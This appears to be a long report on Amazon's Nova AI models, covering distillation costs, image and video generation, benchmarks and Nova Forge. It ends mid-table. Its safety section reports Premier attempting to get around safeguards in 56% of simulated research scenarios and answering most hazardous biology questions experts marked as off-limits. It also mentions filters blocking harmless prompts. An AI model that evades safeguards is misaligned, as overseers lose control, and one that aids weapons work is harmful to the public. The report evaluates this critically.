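In its launch post, AWS explained distillation with an application for investment research. Premier acted as a supervisor. It took a question, such as one about trends in renewable energy investments, split it into steps and sent each step to a Nova Pro agent connected to a source of financial data. It then combined the results into a report. To make this faster and cheaper, AWS proposed training Nova Micro to take over as supervisor:

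1. The customer collects prompts that are typical of the job. If the customer has switched on logging, Bedrock can take them from past requests.
2. Premier answers each prompt. The prompts and answers together become the training examples, so nobody has to write model answers by hand.
3. The customer fine-tunes Micro, the student, on these examples. Training adjusts Micro's parameters so that, given the prompt and the answer so far, it assigns a higher probability to the token that Premier wrote next.
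4. The customer tests the student, ideally on prompts that were not in the training examples, and compares its accuracy and speed with Premier's.
5. If the results are good enough, the customer deploys the student and stops paying for Premier on routine requests.

The student improves mainly on tasks like those in the examples, and it learns the teacher's mistakes along with its good answers. The student also keeps its own limits, so a distilled Micro still cannot process images.

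AWS reported one result, for a version of Nova Pro that it distilled from Premier to choose tools and call APIs. It said the distilled model's accuracy in calling APIs was 20% higher than the base model's, and that the model consistently matched Premier. AWS did not describe the test or give the base model's accuracy, so the size of the gain is unclear. If the base model got 70% of calls right, "20% higher" could mean 84% or 90%.

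On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of the same skill, Premier scored 63.7% and Nova Pro 60.8%. A student that only matched Premier on this test would improve by about 5%. AWS must have used a narrower task on which Premier had a much bigger lead. Customers could expect a gain like AWS's only if Premier was also far ahead of Pro on their own task.

AWS was already offering Nova Pro as a teacher for distilling Lite and Micro in December 2024. Premier gave better answers for smaller models to train on and could also serve as a teacher for Pro. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that Premier was not particularly special as a teacher compared with other models on the market.

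### When distillation pays

Distillation has a cost at the start and saves money on every later request. The number of requests needed to break even is

setup cost ÷ (teacher's cost per request − student's cost per request)

Generating 10,000 training examples with Premier as the teacher cost $50, at 1,000 input and 200 output tokens each. Training, testing and staff time cost much more, and the table assumes a total setup cost of $5,000. It also assumes that AWS charges the same per token for a distilled model as for the standard one. A customer who had to reserve computing capacity for a custom model would need more requests to break even.

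| Model | Cost per million requests | Saving compared with Premier | Requests to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | $5,000 | – | – |
| Distilled Nova Pro | $1,440 | $3,560 | 1.40 million |
| Distilled Nova Lite | $108 | $4,892 | 1.02 million |
| Distilled Nova Micro | $63 | $4,937 | 1.01 million |

A company with a million requests a month would recover its $5,000 in about six weeks with Pro and in a month with Lite or Micro. With 10,000 requests a month, recovering it with Pro would take almost 12 years, so the company would do better to keep using Premier. Lite and Micro save almost the same amount, so it makes sense to pick whichever is more accurate.

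The financial case for distilling Premier into a smaller Nova model looks weaker when the alternative is another company's small model. GPT-4.1 mini cost half as much as a distilled Nova Pro and needed no special training, although distilled Lite and Micro were still far cheaper than GPT-4.1 mini. Premier was therefore most useful as a teacher model for companies with a narrow, repetitive task, a very large number of requests and a reason to stay on AWS.

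### Was Premier safe to release?

In February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework, a set of rules for testing its most capable models before release. It covers three risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and automated AI research. Each risk has a critical threshold, and Amazon may not deploy a model that crosses one until it has appropriate safeguards. Senior leaders must approve those safeguards before deployment, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

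When Amazon released Premier, it said the model was below all three thresholds but gave no scores. In July, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, a paper by Krishna, Mehrabi and other Amazon employees (2025), described the tests in detail. Two outside organisations reviewed parts of the evidence: Nemesys Insights, which had also worked on the first Nova models, and METR, a research group that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own.

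The evidence is strongest for AI research. A model would cross this threshold if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous new models. Krishna and colleagues gave Premier tasks from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems. One task was to repair a language model with a damaged component. Premier worked out much of the model's structure from error messages, but the repaired version it submitted crashed. METR examined six of the tasks and found that every solution either did not work or was clearly worse than the reference solution.

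Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked towards a research goal under pressure to misbehave. Other AI models checked the results for unsafe tool use and attempts to get around safeguards. They flagged behaviour in 56% of the scenarios with Premier, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. Krishna and colleagues attributed the increase to Premier's more complex behaviour and said that none of it crossed a threshold. METR found no sabotage or strategic deception in the logs it saw.

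Premier had more knowledge of cyber operations than Nova Pro but was no better at carrying out attacks. The researchers tested it on 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a program or decode a message to find hidden text. Premier solved a simple one by identifying a program as compressed, unpacking it and running it. On harder ones it usually described a sensible plan but failed to carry it out. Amazon's own security staff also tried to get it to write malware and find unknown flaws in software, and concluded that Premier was below the threshold. No outside group reviewed the cyber evaluation.

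Krishna and colleagues attributed many of the unfinished attacks to safety training rather than a lack of skill. But Premier also left harmless programming tasks unfinished, so a lack of skill is at least as good an explanation. The tests could not show which explanation was right because Amazon had left its safety filters on. In one challenge, a filter stopped Premier just before it produced the final attack code. METR noticed active filters in the research simulations too, and recommended repeating some tests without them. Amazon's framework calls for "maximal capability evaluations", which are difficult to do while a filter is blocking answers.

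The biology results were the most worrying. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, Premier scored 84%, two points more than Nova Pro. It improved more on laboratory procedures, choosing the right correction for a faulty protocol 48% of the time, compared with 34% for Pro. Nemesys also asked Premier 120 questions that might help someone develop a biological weapon, and three experts scored each answer. Premier refused 17% outright, partly avoided 18% and answered the rest. It answered 61% of the questions the experts marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

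Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold, which concerns whether a non-expert could reliably make and use a weapon with the model's help. This study could not measure that directly because nobody in it attempted a task with and without Premier. Krishna and colleagues called the analysis limited and exploratory, but concluded that Premier was safe for public release. The gaps in Premier's answers make that conclusion plausible, but the refusal system was a weak safeguard because it let through most of the questions it should have stopped.

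Amazon promised more rigorous studies for later models. In January 2026 it published *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, again with Nemesys and METR as reviewers. The paper reports that the model showed substantially more knowledge of weapons and cybersecurity than earlier generations, and concludes, as the previous evaluation did, that the model is safe to release.

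## How did Canvas and Reel make images and video?

Canvas and Reel were diffusion models, like most AI image and video generators of the time. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until it has a picture that fits the customer's text. Canvas made and edited still images, and Reel made short silent videos. Amazon intended both for advertising, marketing and entertainment. It sold them from December 2024 until it retired them in September 2026.

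### From noise to a picture

To train a diffusion model, developers take an image with a caption, add a known amount of random noise, and have the model predict the noise. In the standard version of the method, the noisy image is

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

where a runs from 1 (a clean image) down to 0 (pure noise). Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. Because the model also receives the caption, it learns which patterns go with which words.

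To generate a new image, Canvas ran the process in reverse. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* describes these steps:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide the rest of the process.
2. The system fills a small grid with random numbers.
3. The diffusion model removes some of the noise from the grid, and repeats this until the grid is clean.
4. A decoder expands the grid into a full-size image.

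The grid is a compressed version of an image, called a latent. A separate network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress images into latents and to rebuild images from them. Generation takes much less computation with compression because the diffusion model processes the whole grid at every step. Amazon did not publish its compression ratio. Stable Diffusion, an earlier model of the same kind, compressed a 512 × 512 image 48-fold, from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

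Customers could adjust the process with a few settings, which AWS lists in its service card, AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025). The seed determined the starting noise, so a new seed gave a different picture for the same prompt. A negative prompt named things to leave out. The "CFG scale" controlled how closely the image followed the prompt. CFG usually stands for classifier-free guidance, in which the model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

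prediction = without prompt + scale × (with prompt − without prompt)

A higher scale gives images that match the prompt more closely but vary less.

Canvas learned from captioned pictures and had no 3D models of objects or rules for how light behaves. AWS warned that Canvas might draw noses, fingers and toes incorrectly or light a scene inconsistently. AWS also told customers not to expect coherent text in images, although short phrases on a sign could work. This was a limitation for an advertising tool, because many adverts contain words.

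### What video adds

A six-second clip from Reel had 144 frames of 1280 × 720 pixels. That is about 133 million pixels, 127 times as many as in a 1024 × 1024 image, so compression matters even more for video.

A video's frames also have to be consistent with one another. If a model made each frame separately, a dog's markings might change 24 times a second. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Reel* (2025), Reel first turned the noise into a compressed version of several key frames, then expanded that into the full video. It had learned how things usually move by training on captioned videos.

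Customers controlled the camera through the prompt. Reel recognised more than 20 camera movements, including "zoom" and "dolly forward", which moves the camera towards the subject. In its launch demonstration, AWS asked Reel for a video of a seashell in gentle waves at sunset, with the camera zooming in very close. Customers could also supply a picture as the first frame. AWS supplied a photograph of a coastline and asked for the view from a drone flying over it.

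### Making and editing images with Canvas

Canvas accepted English prompts of up to 1,024 characters. It made images of up to 2048 × 2048 pixels, with aspect ratios from 1:4 to 4:1. An image of up to 1024 × 1024 pixels cost $0.04, and the largest images cost $0.08. *Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices* lists prices of $0.04 to $0.12 for OpenAI's DALL·E 3, which had a lower maximum resolution.

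Much of Canvas's appeal was in its editing features:

| Feature | What the customer supplied | What Canvas produced |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | An image, the area to change and a text prompt | The same image with an object replaced or removed |
| Outpainting | An image, the area to keep and a text prompt | The same subject with a new background or a wider view |
| Colour guidance | A text prompt and a list of colour codes | A new image in those colours |
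| Image conditioning | A reference image and a text prompt | A new image with the same layout |
| Image variation | One or more images | Similar images with different details |
| Background removal | An image | The subject on a transparent background |

Inpainting and outpainting depend on a mask, which marks the part of the image that the model may change. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas update* compares it to the tape painters put over areas they don't want to paint. Customers could supply a mask as a black-and-white image or describe the area in words. For example, a furniture shop could name the sofa in a photograph and ask for a leather one, and Canvas would find the original sofa's outline.

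From April 2025, customers could also fine-tune Canvas on their own pictures to match a brand's style (AWS News Feed, 2025). They had to reserve computing capacity to use the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning suited companies that needed a lot of images.

AWS added virtual try-on to Canvas in July 2025. A customer sent one photograph of a person and another of a garment, and Canvas produced a picture of the person wearing the garment. The feature could also place furniture in a room. The same update added eight preset styles, including graphic novel and photorealism.

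Virtual try-on could show how a jacket might look on a shopper but not whether it would fit. AWS said it could not guarantee accurate sizing, and that Canvas might add, remove or replace clothes underneath an outer garment. With furniture, Canvas sometimes had to invent sides that the photograph did not show.

The Japanese cloud consultant たかくに (Takakuni) found similar problems in *Amazon Nova Canvas の virtual try-on で試着させたいユーザーを限定してみた* (2025). Takakuni gave Canvas a photograph of several men and a picture of a gold jacket. With the default settings and several seeds, Canvas put the jacket on only one man and also changed the colour of his trousers. But *Unleash Your Creativity* (2025), a developer's account of building a prototype app, praised Canvas's range of editing tools.

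### Longer videos with Reel 1.1

At launch, Reel could make only a single six-second shot at 24 frames a second. This took about 90 seconds, according to AWS's *Video generation access and usage*. The customer submitted a request, and Bedrock saved the finished file to the customer's AWS storage.

Reel 1.1, released in April 2025, generated single shots faster and at higher quality, and could join up to 20 of them into a two-minute video. AWS's *Amazon Nova Reel 1.1* describes two modes for making these longer videos. In automated mode, the customer wrote one prompt of up to 4,000 characters and chose the video's length. In manual mode, the customer wrote a separate prompt of up to 512 characters for each shot and could supply a starting image for each. AWS demonstrated manual mode with eight shots of a lone penguin and a collapsing glacier.

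Reel 1.1 kept the style consistent from shot to shot, but no shot could last longer than six seconds. A two-minute video took 14 to 17 minutes to generate and had no sound. AWS's video team added the music in the company's examples.

### What did a finished clip cost?

Pump's *Amazon Nova Pricing* lists Reel at $0.08 per second of video. At that price, a six-second clip cost $0.48, the 48-second penguin video $3.84, and a two-minute video $9.60.

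The real cost was higher because some clips were unusable. On average, a customer paid

cost of one attempt ÷ share of attempts that are usable

If one clip in four was good enough, a finished six-second clip cost $0.48 ÷ 0.25 = $1.92.

Reel 1.1 also saved each shot as a separate file, so an editor could replace only the bad ones. This could save a lot of money on long videos. If each shot had a 90% chance of being usable, the chance that all 20 shots in a two-minute video were usable would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At $9.60 per attempt, remaking the whole video until every shot was usable would cost an average of $79. Replacing only the bad shots would lower the average to $9.60 ÷ 0.9 = $10.67, plus the editor's time. The replacement shots would still have to match the rest of the video.

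### Amazon's preference tests

Amazon paid an outside company to have people compare its models with rivals. The raters saw two results for the same prompt, without knowing which model made each, and chose the better one or called it a tie.

Amazon tested Canvas on about 1,000 prompts, mostly from public collections, and Reel on about 700, covering people, animals, landscapes and other subjects. Three raters judged each pair of videos, and the majority decided. "Consistency" in the table below means that subjects and backgrounds kept their shape and appearance throughout the clip. All figures are percentages.

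| Comparison | Nova preferred | Tie | Rival preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Canvas and DALL·E 3:** image quality | 54.5 | 6.4 | 39.1 |
| **Canvas and DALL·E 3:** following the prompt | 39.4 | 22.5 | 38.1 |
| **Canvas and Google's Imagen 3:** image quality | 48.2 | 5.3 | 46.5 |
| **Canvas and Google's Imagen 3:** following the prompt | 38.4 | 28.1 | 33.5 |
| **Reel and Runway Gen-3 Alpha:** video quality | 56.4 | 9.9 | 33.7 |
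| **Reel and Runway Gen-3 Alpha:** consistency | 67.0 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
| **Reel and Luma 1.6:** video quality | 51.1 | 3.4 | 45.5 |
| **Reel and Luma 1.6:** consistency | 74.7 | 5.1 | 20.2 |

Nova won all eight comparisons, but four of the wins are small enough to be chance. With this many prompts, the margin of error on the gap between two models is five to seven percentage points. Canvas clearly beat DALL·E 3 on image quality, and Reel clearly beat Runway on both measures and Luma on consistency.

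Reel had a large lead on consistency, but a clip is easier to keep consistent when little in it moves. Amazon counted the amount of motion under video quality, where Reel's lead over Luma was much smaller.

In the Canvas test, Amazon also left out any prompt that either model's safety filter had blocked. That made the comparison of pictures fairer, but the results don't account for customers who get no picture because a filter refuses a harmless prompt.

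Canvas also led on two automated measures. TIFA checks whether an image matches its prompt by having a model answer questions about the image. Canvas scored 0.897, barely ahead of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at 0.891. On ImageReward, which predicts human preferences, Canvas led by more, scoring 1.250 to Stable Diffusion's 1.082.

### Where would Canvas rank?

There is little independent evidence of how well the models performed. Artificial Analysis has people choose between two images without knowing which models made them, and uses their votes to calculate Elo ratings, a system from chess. Its *Text to Image Leaderboard* had 165 entries in late September 2026, and Canvas was not among them. Amazon's two older Titan image models ranked 152nd and 158th.

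Amazon's own tests allow a rough estimate, because both of Canvas's rivals in them are on the leaderboard. Under the usual Elo formula, the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Based on its results against two rated models, Canvas would have ranked between about 87th and 132nd. DALL·E 3 had a rating of 776. Canvas beat it on image quality in 58% of comparisons, leaving out ties, which corresponds to a lead of 58 points and a rating of about 834. Imagen 3 had a rating of 915, and Canvas beat it narrowly, which corresponds to a rating of about 921.

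The two estimates are far apart, and the lower one is probably more accurate. The leaderboard lists a December 2024 version of Imagen 3, which is probably newer than the one Amazon tested. Amazon's raters and prompts also differed from those in the arena. Both estimates still put Canvas well above Titan and in the lower half of the 2026 field.

### Filters, watermarks and copyright

Like the text models, Canvas and Reel had filters for both prompts and results. Customers could not turn them off. The filters were meant to stop violent, hateful and sexual content, as well as images of famous people that could spread disinformation.

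| AWS's test | Canvas | Reel 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked | 98.8% | 96.4% |
| Harmless prompts allowed | 98.1% | 92.1% |

Reel's filter let through three times the share of harmful prompts that Canvas's did. It also blocked about one harmless prompt in 13, compared with one in 53 for Canvas. The harmless prompts were common nouns and short phrases, which should have been easy to classify. AWS wrote or chose most of the test prompts and did not publish them, so customers could not compare the results with those of other companies.

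Amazon marked the output with an invisible watermark and with Content Credentials, a record attached to the file that names the model and the service that produced it. Reel's watermark was in every frame and was designed to survive video compression. Content Credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Canvas had them from the start, but Reel 1.1 added them only to videos made on or after June 17, 2025, according to AWS News Feed's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Nova Reel 1.1* (2025).

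Anyone can read Content Credentials with a free online tool, but a screenshot does not preserve them. The watermark is harder to remove, but customers had no documented way to check for it. AWS's service cards mention the detection tool that Amazon had promised, but Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* points out that Bedrock's user guide and API reference do not explain how to run it.

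Amazon also protected customers against copyright claims. If a photographer sued a retailer because a Canvas image copied her work, AWS would cover the claim, with no upper limit. The protection also covered claims about the data Amazon used to train the models. This was valuable to large companies because Amazon did not name its training datasets, so their lawyers could not judge the risk themselves. Customers still had to comply with privacy and likeness laws when they edited pictures of real people.

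### How rivals moved on

Image models improved quickly after Canvas's launch. OpenAI released GPT Image 1 in April 2025, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, nicknamed Nano Banana, that August. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked them 36th and 54th, with ratings of 1010 and 986, both well above either estimate for Canvas. The top model, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, had a rating of 1195, which implies that voters would prefer it to Canvas in roughly 83% to 89% of comparisons.

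The best images cost more than Canvas's, at about $0.21 each for Sunburst, but Canvas was no longer good value among cheaper models. ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, released in September 2025, cost $0.03 per image and was rated 1028. Meta's Muse Image, from July 2026, cost $0.01 per image and was rated 1112.

The biggest change in video was sound. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed 23 models that generated sound along with the picture, which Reel never did. The table compares the price per minute of Reel's 720p video with that of sharper 1080p video from four of these models.

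| Model | Released | Sound | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nova Reel** | December 2024 | No | $4.80 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast (open weights) | March 2026 | Yes | $2.40 |
| Google Veo 3.1 Lite | March 2026 | Yes | $4.80 |
| OpenAI Sora 2 | December 2025 | Yes | $6.00 |
| Google Veo 3.1 | January 2026 | Yes | $24.00 |

By the spring of 2026, a customer could pay Google the same price as Reel's and get a sharper picture with sound.

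The leading companies in video also changed. On December 10, 2025, Google and OpenAI held the top six places in LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025), another ranking based on votes. By May 12, 2026, ByteDance was first and Alibaba second on the same site, now called Arena (2026). Amazon released no major new version of Reel after 1.1. Its next image generator was part of Nova 2 Omni, which never went on general sale.

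## What did Nova 2 add, and what was Omni?

Nova 2 added reasoning and Omni, a single model that could take in text, images, video and speech and produce text and images. Amazon announced four Nova 2 models at re:Invent on December 2, 2025. Customers could use Lite and the speech model, Sonic, that day. Pro and Omni were previews and never went on general sale.

### What the new models cost

Nova 2 Lite cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and Nova 2 Pro cost $1.25 and $10, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*. The first Nova Lite had cost $0.06 and $0.24, so output on the Lite model was now about ten times as expensive. The million customer service requests a month in the earlier examples would cost $108 on Nova Lite, $800 on Nova 2 Lite without reasoning, and $3,250 on Nova 2 Pro.

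Amazon preferred to compare Nova 2 Lite with Premier, its previous top model. In its technical report on Nova 2, Amazon wrote that Lite was better at multi-step problems and agent tasks, cost a seventh as much and ran up to five times faster. The scores support the first of these claims, with Lite getting 79.6% on GPQA Diamond to Premier's 56.9%, and 91.0% on the AIME mathematics competition to Premier's 17.3%.

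However, Nova had lost its price advantage over rivals outside Bedrock. Nova 2 Lite cost the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Nova 2 Pro cost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Anthropic's comparable models were still more expensive.

### Extended thinking

Lite, Pro and Omni had extended thinking, with low, medium and high effort settings. Customers chose the setting for each request, so one application could answer simple questions immediately and spend longer on difficult ones. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Lite, a fast, cost-effective reasoning model* demonstrates extended thinking with the problem of supplying 200 shops from 5 warehouses and 12 distribution centres, with no shop more than 50 miles from a centre. The model's reply contained its reasoning, then its recommendation.

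On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Lite's accuracy rose with each increase in effort, but so did the number of tokens it generated. Those extra tokens weaken the claim that Lite cost a seventh as much as Premier. Assuming AWS charged for reasoning at the output price, a request with 1,000 input tokens and a 200-token reply cost more on Lite than on Premier once Lite generated more than about 1,700 tokens of reasoning. A hard mathematics problem can easily take more than that. Lite was much cheaper than Premier for routine work, but not necessarily for the kind of problem on which it scored so much higher.

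### A million tokens and two built-in tools

All four models had a context window of one million tokens, which SiliconANGLE equated to about 1,500 pages of text or 75,000 lines of code. Premier already had a window of that size, but the original Lite and Pro accepted only 300,000 tokens.

The long window worked well in Amazon's tests. On LongCodeBench, a multiple-choice test about very large collections of code, Lite and Pro both scored 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 82%, and Premier scored 42%. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%.

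Each question that filled Lite's context window cost $0.30. Many providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. They store the processed opening of a prompt and charge less when the customer sends it again. Amazon's cached price for Lite was $0.03 per million tokens, but Nova models could cache at most 20,000 tokens, according to AWS's model card for Lite, so caching could save only about half a cent per question. A law firm asking 100 questions about the same million-token case file would have paid about $30.

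Lite and Pro also came with two tools. Web grounding searched the internet and cited its sources, which helped with questions about events after October 2025, when Lite's training data ended. A code interpreter let the model write a program, run it and use the result in its answer, which is more reliable for long calculations than having a language model do them itself.

### How Lite and Pro compared with rivals

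The table below shows some scores from Amazon's technical report, as percentages. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions. In τ²-bench, the model acts as a customer service agent who must use a company's software and follow its rules. The τ²-bench scores here are for a telecoms company. MMMU-Pro contains college-level questions about images.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | IFBench | τ²-bench (telecoms) | SWE-bench Verified | MMMU-Pro |
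|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nova 2 Lite** | 79.6 | 91.0 | 70.8 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.0 | 80.7 | 54.3 | 54.7 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.3 | 91.1 | 75.4 | 71.1 | 71.0 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.8 | 72.0 | 50.3 | 31.6 | 48.9 | 69.0 |
| **Nova 2 Pro** | 81.4 | 92.3 | 80.2 | 92.7 | 61.5 | 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 57.3 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 69.0 |
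| GPT-5.1 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 72.9 | 81.9 | 76.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 91.9 | 95.0 | 70.4 | 87.1 | 76.2 | 81.0 |

Lite was competitive with other companies' small models. Amazon said in its launch announcement that Lite was "equal or better" on 13 of 15 tests against Claude Haiku 4.5, 14 of 18 against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11 of 17 against GPT-5 mini.

Pro did less well against the large models. By Amazon's count, it matched or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 15 of 19, but GPT-5.1 on only 8 of 16 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 8 of 18. Amazon nevertheless describes Pro in its technical report as matching or exceeding all of them "across broad benchmarks".

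Pro did best at following instructions and at telecoms customer service, where it had the highest scores in the table. Artificial Analysis, rather than Amazon, measured the telecoms scores. Pro was much weaker at understanding images, scoring below even GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on MMMU-Pro.

Software engineering was another weakness. One of the report's highlights is Pro's score of 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but Pro needed extra computation and Amazon's own agent software to reach it. Its ordinary score was 61.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 73.3%.

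Pro cost four times as much as Lite but scored less than two points higher on GPQA Diamond, AIME and MMMU-Pro. Customers had good reason to choose Pro for coding or complicated agent work, but not for general questions.

### What Omni combined

Omni accepted text, documents, images, video and audio, and produced text and images but not speech or video. It could read more than 200 languages and understand speech in ten, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Omni in Preview* (2025). AWS called it the industry's first reasoning model with that combination of inputs and outputs.

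Omni could also process a video's soundtrack, which the first Nova models did not. For a job like Prime Video's season recaps, it could in principle use both the dialogue and the action without a separate script.

Companies already did this kind of work by chaining separate models. Suppose a manufacturer wants to turn a recorded product demonstration into an illustrated advert. A speech model transcribes the presenter, and a video model describes the footage. A language model then writes the advert and a prompt for an image generator, which draws the illustration.

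Each model in this chain receives only what the previous one passed on. The transcript leaves out the presenter's tone of voice. The image generator receives a phrase such as "a blue kettle with a curved handle", so the kettle it draws probably won't match the one in the video. Mistakes also add up. If each of the four models works correctly 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole chain works 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time.

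With Omni, the original recording could stay in the context window while the model wrote the text and made the picture. The customer could then ask in ordinary language for changes such as a different background. The customer also had only one model to pay for, test and update.

The advantage of a chain of models is that the customer can choose the best one for each step and replace any of them later. A customer who liked Omni's speech recognition but not its pictures would have had to add another image generator, and would again be maintaining a chain. Whether Omni was worth using therefore depended on how well it did each of its jobs.

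### How good was Omni?

Omni was about as capable as Nova 2 Lite but handled more kinds of input and output. It scored 80.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, while Lite scored 80.9%. On AIME, Omni was one point ahead. Adding sound and image generation seems to have barely reduced its reasoning ability. Like Lite, Omni was not a frontier model, and Amazon compared it with GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than with OpenAI's and Google's best models.

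| Test | Nova 2 Omni | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 80.7 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 92.1 | 72.0 | 91.1 |
| Telecoms customer service (τ²-bench) | 80.0 | 31.6 | 71.1 |
| Questions about images (MMMU-Pro) | 61.4 | 69.0 | 74.1 |
| Questions about videos (Video-MME) | 77.9 | 74.4 | – |
| Combining sound and picture (MAVERIX) | 66.6 | 67.4 | – |
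| Audio reasoning (MMAU) | 75.3 | 67.4 | – |

Omni was best at audio. Its transcripts of Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, had errors in 5.7% of words, compared with 7.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o transcription model. On MMAU, a set of questions about speech, music and other sounds, Omni scored eight points higher than Gemini and almost 15 points higher than GPT-4o's audio model.

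Omni did less well on MAVERIX, whose questions require a model to use a video's sound and picture together. A unified model should be good at this, but Omni scored slightly below Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model that customers could already buy. Amazon wrote in its announcement that there were "no comparable models in the industry" to Omni. This was true of Omni's full combination of abilities, since Gemini 2.5 Flash could not produce images, but the two models were comparable for customers who only wanted to understand mixed media.

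Amazon also claimed a very large lead on finding objects in pictures. On RefCOCOg, which tests whether a model can locate the object a phrase describes, Omni scored 86.3%, compared with 32.0% for GPT-5 mini and 19.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Amazon tested the rivals itself. Gaps that big may partly reflect the format in which each model gives coordinates, rather than how accurately it locates objects.

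### Omni's pictures

To test image generation, Amazon ran a blind comparison like the one for Canvas, with 1,000 new prompts. It counted each tie as half a win, so a winning rate above 50% means raters preferred Omni. The Flux models are from Black Forest Labs, a German company.

| Rival | All prompts | People | Nature and landscapes | Text in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Canvas | 85.8% | 86.9% | 86.9% | 94.8% |
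| Flux.1 Kontext Pro | 63.3% | 68.4% | 56.5% | 79.7% |
| Flux.1 Kontext Max | 59.8% | 63.7% | 54.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT Image 1 | 42.3% | 49.2% | 35.2% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 39.2% | 42.1% | 34.4% | 38.1% |

Omni was much better than Canvas, especially at pictures containing words, which Canvas often got wrong. But it lost to OpenAI's and Google's models, and neither loss was due to chance, since the margin of error with about 1,000 prompts is roughly three percentage points. In its announcement, Amazon overstated Omni's quality by describing its images as similar to those of other leading models.

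These results also suggest that Canvas was worse than Amazon's 2024 tests implied. On the Artificial Analysis scale described earlier, where GPT Image 1 had 1010 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 986, Omni would have scored about 910 to 956. Canvas would have scored only about 600 to 640, compared with the 834 to 921 estimated from the older tests. The new prompts were designed to test lettering, physics and spatial relationships, so they may have been unusually hard for Canvas.

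Omni did better at editing. Amazon tested it on ImgEdit, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 grades edited pictures from 1 to 5. Omni averaged 4.12, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (4.24) and GPT Image 1 (4.20), and ahead of both Flux models. It had the highest score for replacing one object with another. It trailed its rivals most at changing backgrounds, where it scored 3.41 and the other four models all scored above 4. This weakness mattered because Amazon promoted Omni to marketing teams, who often need pictures of the same product in different settings.

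### Who could use Omni?

Omni never became generally available. Amazon offered early access to all customers of Nova Forge, its service for building custom models, and told anyone interested to contact their AWS account team. SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025) reports that Amazon told CNBC Forge cost $100,000 a year.

By the spring of 2026, the opening page of AWS's user guide, *What is Amazon Nova 2?*, covered Lite and Sonic but not Omni or Pro. In August, LLM Reference's *Amazon Nova 2 Omni* still described Omni as an early-access model that customers could not buy by the token on Bedrock. By then Amazon was winding Omni down, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*.

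Because access was restricted, few outsiders could check Amazon's claims. METR and Nemesys Insights, which had reviewed Premier's safety, also assessed Nova 2 Lite and Pro, but Amazon evaluated Omni's dangerous capabilities without them.

### How Nova Forge worked

Nova Forge let a company add its own data while a Nova model was still partly trained. Amazon called the results "Novellas".

The idea depends on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Amazon provided checkpoints from pretraining, from mid-training, which adds more specialised material, and from post-training, when the model learns to follow instructions. A customer's ordinary fine-tuning starts after all three stages and works well for teaching a finished model a format, a tone or a narrow task. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* argues that fine-tuning comes too late to teach a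 whole field, because a fully trained model is hard to steer towards a new subject.

A company can instead continue pretraining with its own documents, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, because new training changes the parameters that hold the model's existing abilities. If a drug company trains a model only on chemistry papers, the training does nothing to preserve the model's ability to write good emails or follow instructions, and those skills can deteriorate.

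Forge reduced this risk by mixing Amazon's training data with the customer's. In simplified form, training then minimises

total error = share × error on customer's data + (1 − share) × error on Amazon's data

If the customer's data makes up 20% of the training data, most of the training still reinforces what the model could already do. With a higher share, the model learns more about the customer's field but is more likely to forget earlier skills.

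| Method | Starts from | Training data | Main drawback |
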